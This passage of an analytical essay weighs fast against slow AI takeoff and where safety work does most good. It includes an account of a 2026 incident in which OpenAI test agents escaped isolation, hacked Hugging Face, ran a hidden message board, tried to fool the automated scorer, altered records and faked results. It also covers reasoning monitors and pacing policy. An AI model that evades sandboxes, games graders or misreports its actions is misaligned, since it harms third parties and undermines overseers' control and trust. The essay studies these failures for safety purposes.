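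Both arguments depend on what an AI gains by hiding. A model that cheats at programming will annoy its users whether or not its developers notice, but a model waiting for an opportunity to seize power has a strong reason to please its users. One commenter under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* suggests that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected stronger rivals to replace it soon. That attempt would be a warning shot, but developers would learn little from it about a later AI that was 95% confident of winning.

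Visible failures help only if somebody acts on them, and Christiano, too, doubts that ordinary business pressure will be enough to get alignment solved in time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he says companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it until too late.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

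In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, without all the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

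The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board over a week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject it, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, none of which improved their scores.

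The incident only partly supports Wentworth's argument. Agents tried to alter records of their actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, though these were obvious trial runs. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to fool the scorer, and only rarely to deceive people. Many also wrote down their reasoning openly, including doubts about whether they were allowed to do this, and some refused to take part.

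The larger failure was that people did not act on what they could see. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not see the significance of this. Their staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected server, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board by a different method. *AGI Ruin* had warned that a problem might return after a first patch suppressed it. Here the patch did not even target the underlying behaviour, which had been growing more common during training.

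OpenAI already had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging for iterative alignment, because an existing method might have prevented the breach. The breach also shows that such methods help only if companies apply them to their most dangerous work.

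Shlegeris was right that a small disaster could expose a problem. Ordinary users could not have exposed it, because the main model was internal and OpenAI never meant to release it. If AI research inside laboratories drives a fast takeoff, the riskiest models may have no outside users until very late.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above a set level use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The METR and Redwood investigators did not assess these measures, so the evidence that they work comes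 from OpenAI.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked companies to log such events and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. In September its president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for pacing. He argues that a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage.

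The warning shot quickly led to better security and a costly pause at the company responsible, but there is much less sign that it slowed the industry as a whole. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, complains that AI leaders publish warnings, sign letters about slowing down and then go back to building more powerful systems. It would be risky to assume that a similar event during a months-long takeoff would produce a coordinated response in time.

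### Using AI to do alignment research

If people have too little time to solve alignment, AI might do much of the work. Christiano argued in 2022 that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also greatly speed up alignment research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has come close to that level of usefulness, but they do not show how much alignment research has sped up.

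If AI speeds up alignment research and progress toward superintelligence equally, alignment that was going to be late will still be late, but by less time. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment needs six more years of research and superintelligence is four years away. If AI triples the speed of both, alignment will take two years and superintelligence will take sixteen months. Delaying superintelligence by eight months would then close the gap, compared with two years at the old pace. Automated alignment research could therefore make a deliberate slowdown much more productive, provided that the research continues during it.

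The main difficulty is checking the results. Christiano says that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot reliably check a plan that depends on facts they do not know, especially if its author may be trying to deceive them.

In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the reviewer says companies can already train models to review transcripts, catch cheating and help study what happens inside other models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects that AI is much better at software engineering than at the conceptual research alignment needs, because training works best when answers are easy to score. Another commenter thinks automated safety research has already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, partly because its experiments need less computing power.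 The reply was that those results are not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. AI help with spotting cheating would have been useful to OpenAI in July, and people can check that help against known cases. But they have no examples of a superintelligence that stayed loyal when it could have taken over. If an AI proposed a convincing way to ensure such loyalty, people would have to decide whether to trust the proposal before they could test it fully.

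In November 2026, according to Patel, Christiano thought that better scoring and fixes for cheating would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

Combining several approaches could give better odds than relying on any one of them. Three independent methods, each with a 30% chance of working, would give about a 66% chance that at least one worked. But their failures are unlikely to be independent, since an AI able to hide its intentions might defeat several methods at once. Developers would also need to know which method had worked. Christiano himself thinks it quite likely that people would lose the ability to control their AI systems at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in Mowshowitz,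 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The plan therefore depends on AI delivering trustworthy alignment research before that point, while people can still check it and act on what they find.

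## Where safety work does most good when the speed is uncertain

Safety researchers have to choose what to work on before they know how long takeoff will last. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, recommend focusing technical work on a fast takeoff even if a slow one is more likely, because early work matters most if takeoff is fast.

A slow takeoff would probably alarm people. Public support for AI safety could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. The newcomers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their research several times more valuable. A fast takeoff leaves no time for this, so the outcome depends much more on what a small number of people did beforehand. An extra unit of early technical work therefore does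 more to lower the chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast.

### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and will get 1,000 person-years of safety work in total, while a slow one has a probability of 0.8 and will get 100,000. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total raises the chance of success by the same amount. The value of one more person-year is then proportional to 1 divided by the total. Weighted by probability, this is 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002 for the fast takeoff and 0.8/100,000 = 0.000008 for the slow one, so an extra person-year is worth 25 times as much when spent preparing for the fast one.

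Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so it helps to see how the answer changes with them:

| Change to the example | Value of an extra person-year, fast against slow |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 1 |
| A fast takeoff has a probability of 0.5 | 100 to 1 |
| Success rises with the square root of total work | 2.5 to 1 |
| Success rises in direct proportion to total work | 1 to 4 |
| Work is 50 times less effective in a fast takeoff | 1 to 2 |
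| In a slow takeoff, one early year does the work of 50 later ones | 1 to 2 |

The choice depends much less on the probability of a fast takeoff than on the assumption about returns. The starting value of 0.2 is close to Erdil's forecast of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and 0.5 is close to Kokotajlo's, but the slow takeoff would deserve priority only if a fast one were less than about 1% likely. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess if nobody knows even roughly how hard alignment is. If it is as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000, the chance that one more person-year will be decisive shrinks as the total work done grows. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay defends such a broad range because no existing argument about the problem's difficulty seems very robust.

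### What could reverse the order

Safety work may be unable to make a fast takeoff safe. If alignment needs at least 10,000 person-years of work, adding one person-year to a total of 1,000 achieves nothing. This is a real problem for the argument, but someone who is 90% sure that a fast takeoff is hopeless, and otherwise accepts the example, should still favour preparing for it by 2.5 to 1. They would have to be more than 96% sure before preparing for a slow takeoff became the better choice.

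Early work could also be worth much more in a slow takeoff than you would estimate by just counting years. Shlegeris thinks of it as a collaboration with many more later researchers, who will be in charge of aligning powerful systems but may not be cautious enough. People who start now should therefore predict which problems industry will neglect, and work on those. He came to think that companies would try simple versions of several well-known alignment ideas anyway, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Finding out where those methods stop working would be more useful.

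In the example, a year of early work must be worth more than 25 later years to change the order. Some projects could be worth that much. For example, a researcher who demonstrates a failure that users never notice, the kind that worries Wentworth, might redirect a whole industrial team. The average project is unlikely to have so much influence, and choosing the exceptional ones requires forecasting what thousands of engineers will find obvious several years from now.

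Some work needs calendar time however many people join. Studying how a model's behaviour changes over two years takes two years, and governments are slow to agree on rules and train inspectors. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that work done in sequence has advantages over work done in parallel, but they expect the amount of extra work done in a slow takeoff to outweigh those advantages. They add that a slower takeoff leaves more time for work in sequence. The need for calendar time is therefore a good reason to start long projects early, but it gives little reason to favour planning for a slow takeoff, except for projects that take longer than a fast takeoff would allow.

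The example also treats safety as a single problem, but a slow takeoff has dangers of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe without any sudden advance or openly hostile AI. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers and customers, which gives people some influence over them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper proposes remedies that are mostly outside technical alignment, including regulation, international coordination and research on how to strengthen human influence.

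*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because failing institutions might also fail to keep AI progress going. Even so, the possibility of gradual disempowerment changes the calculation. If only 500 of the 100,000 person-years in a slow takeoff go to it, and it is as serious and tractable as technical alignment, an extra year on it is worth 0.8/500 = 0.0016, eight times as much as a year spent preparing for a fast takeoff. The calculation should therefore use the number of people who will work on each problem, because a large safety field could still leave some problems almost untouched.

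### Changing the speed itself

Companies and governments can influence the speed of takeoff, which the discussion so far has treated as uncertain but fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when making decisions that could change the speed. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one. A policy that cuts the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 10% lowers the overall risk from 26% to 23%. A planner who took a fast takeoff for granted would see no benefit in the policy.

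Their own example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so it would be a bad design in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand might also be slow to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggest that this might be reason enough to prefer it. They also worry that safety researchers who publicise the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage developers to try it.

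By late 2026 the main proposal for changing the speed was pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued for it in September. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, and researchers could learn little from them about aligning dangerous systems. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan started with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide.

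In a more detailed follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

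Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety, on top of dozens who had already moved. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

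In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He also objects that Amodei recommends longer waits but will not adopt them without assurances that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally, and preferably abandon the project.

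By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would buy 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the range Amodei hopes for. But this is generous, because progress wouldn't stop during each wait. Researchers would keep working with the previous model. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With 14-day waits throughout takeoff, those delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

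These figures are uncertain medians from a single model, but they support Häggström's main point that the measures Anthropic has adopted do not come close to gaining a year. Lifland still welcomes the experiment as practice, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, probably with China's agreement.

Patel suggested making the wait more informative by starting the clock only when the company releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). If a company isn't confident enough to let people use a model, it should not let the model build its successor, because that is more dangerous. Public release would also expose the model to outside users, who might find problems that the developer had missed. However, this rule would pressure companies to release models that people could misuse.

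### Pausing before security is good enough

Christiano wants something stricter than Amodei's waiting period. He thinks AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms and resume only when they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. As Patel summarises the argument, China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies then couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

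*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's evidence that security is weak. Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. He thought fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted few people share his view, but said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

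Christiano's proposal to improve security would preserve the option of slowing takeoff later, when the danger may be clearer and the pressure to continue greater, though it would not align any AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. If it is only months away, there may not be another chance to improve security before then.

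The obvious drawback of a pause is that competitors keep working. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year's pause could use up the whole lead. Christiano answers that a lead is worth little if others can steal it. Another objection, from the discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo that Patel recorded, is that if developers pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. A pause that ends before the public takes the danger seriously might be hard to repeat. This is a good reason to use the pause for visible work with a clear end point, and Christiano's security condition provides one.

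### When slowing down helps

Slower progress is not automatically safer. The economist Li Gan models the trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At any moment, the danger per month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

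where F is the level of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that level in operation, which builds up with every month that passes. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both.

If developers slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they spend more months at that level. A month's pause reduces total hazard by about mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the danger of running the present model for another month. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, m is zero and total hazard rises by about w.

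Gan borrows illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. If developers instead pause for 12 months at the start and move the computing power from capability research to safety research, what they learn cuts all later hazard to about 11% of 1.39, or 0.15. The pause itself adds about 0.01, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total hazard is then 0.16, which corresponds to a 15% risk of catastrophe.

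Those figures are not evidence that pausing works, because Gan did not measure how productive safety research is. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgement that careful regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan's model is more useful for comparing possible dates for a pause. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, but a safety pause helps most at the beginning. After about month 17, a pause increases the risk, because the existing AI model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

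Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests a reason to wait, since researchers may learn more from stronger models. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff while half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start the pause moves to about month nine, but pausing then instead of at the start lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. Waiting for better models to study could therefore be dangerous in practice even if it is right in principle, because nobody will know exactly how much of takeoff is left.

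The benefit of slowing down also depends on who does it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three competing companies with the same 18-month takeoff at full speed. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to about 4%. A single company that adopts the same restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This weakens Häggström's case for unconditional restraint as a way of lowering total risk, although the model leaves out any effect such restraint might have on public opinion.

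A country that slows down alone can keep its lead for only a limited time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a country six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning mostly from the leader and has less and less left to copy. A pause agreed by both countries would last longer, but computing power would keep growing, so either side could make a secret advance more quickly. In Gan's example, the agreement could last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both are shorter than the many years Lifland considers necessary.

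### Work for either speed and bets on one

Security is the clearest example of work that helps at either speed. It lets developers slow down in a fast takeoff without losing their models to someone who won't, and it protects a larger number of valuable systems for longer in a slow one. Cheaper ways to verify what companies and countries are doing with their chips have similar value, and they also make a slow takeoff more likely by helping agreements last longer. Monitoring AI agents also helps at either speed, although the Hugging Face attack suggests that the useful work may be getting companies to use the tools they already have.

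Safety work that is useful at both speeds may still make little difference, because industry may eventually do it anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their secrets, for instance. But in a fast takeoff, industry may act too late. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems only after it had moved staff to the task.

Alignment methods designed for present-day language models are useful mostly if takeoff is fast. If AI research is automated within a year or two, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, and these methods, along with tests of whether to trust an AI with alignment research, may be all that developers have. In a slow takeoff lasting twenty years, AI designs could change enough to make much of this work obsolete, and later researchers could redo the rest with better information.

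Work on gradual disempowerment is closer to a bet on a slow takeoff, because institutions can't adapt much in a few months. So are training new researchers and theoretical programmes that need a decade to produce results. These can still be the right choice for a particular person, because the 25 to 1 ratio compares a year of equally good work in each case. An expert in constitutional law who retrained as a machine-learning engineer might still be learning the job when a fast takeoff ended.
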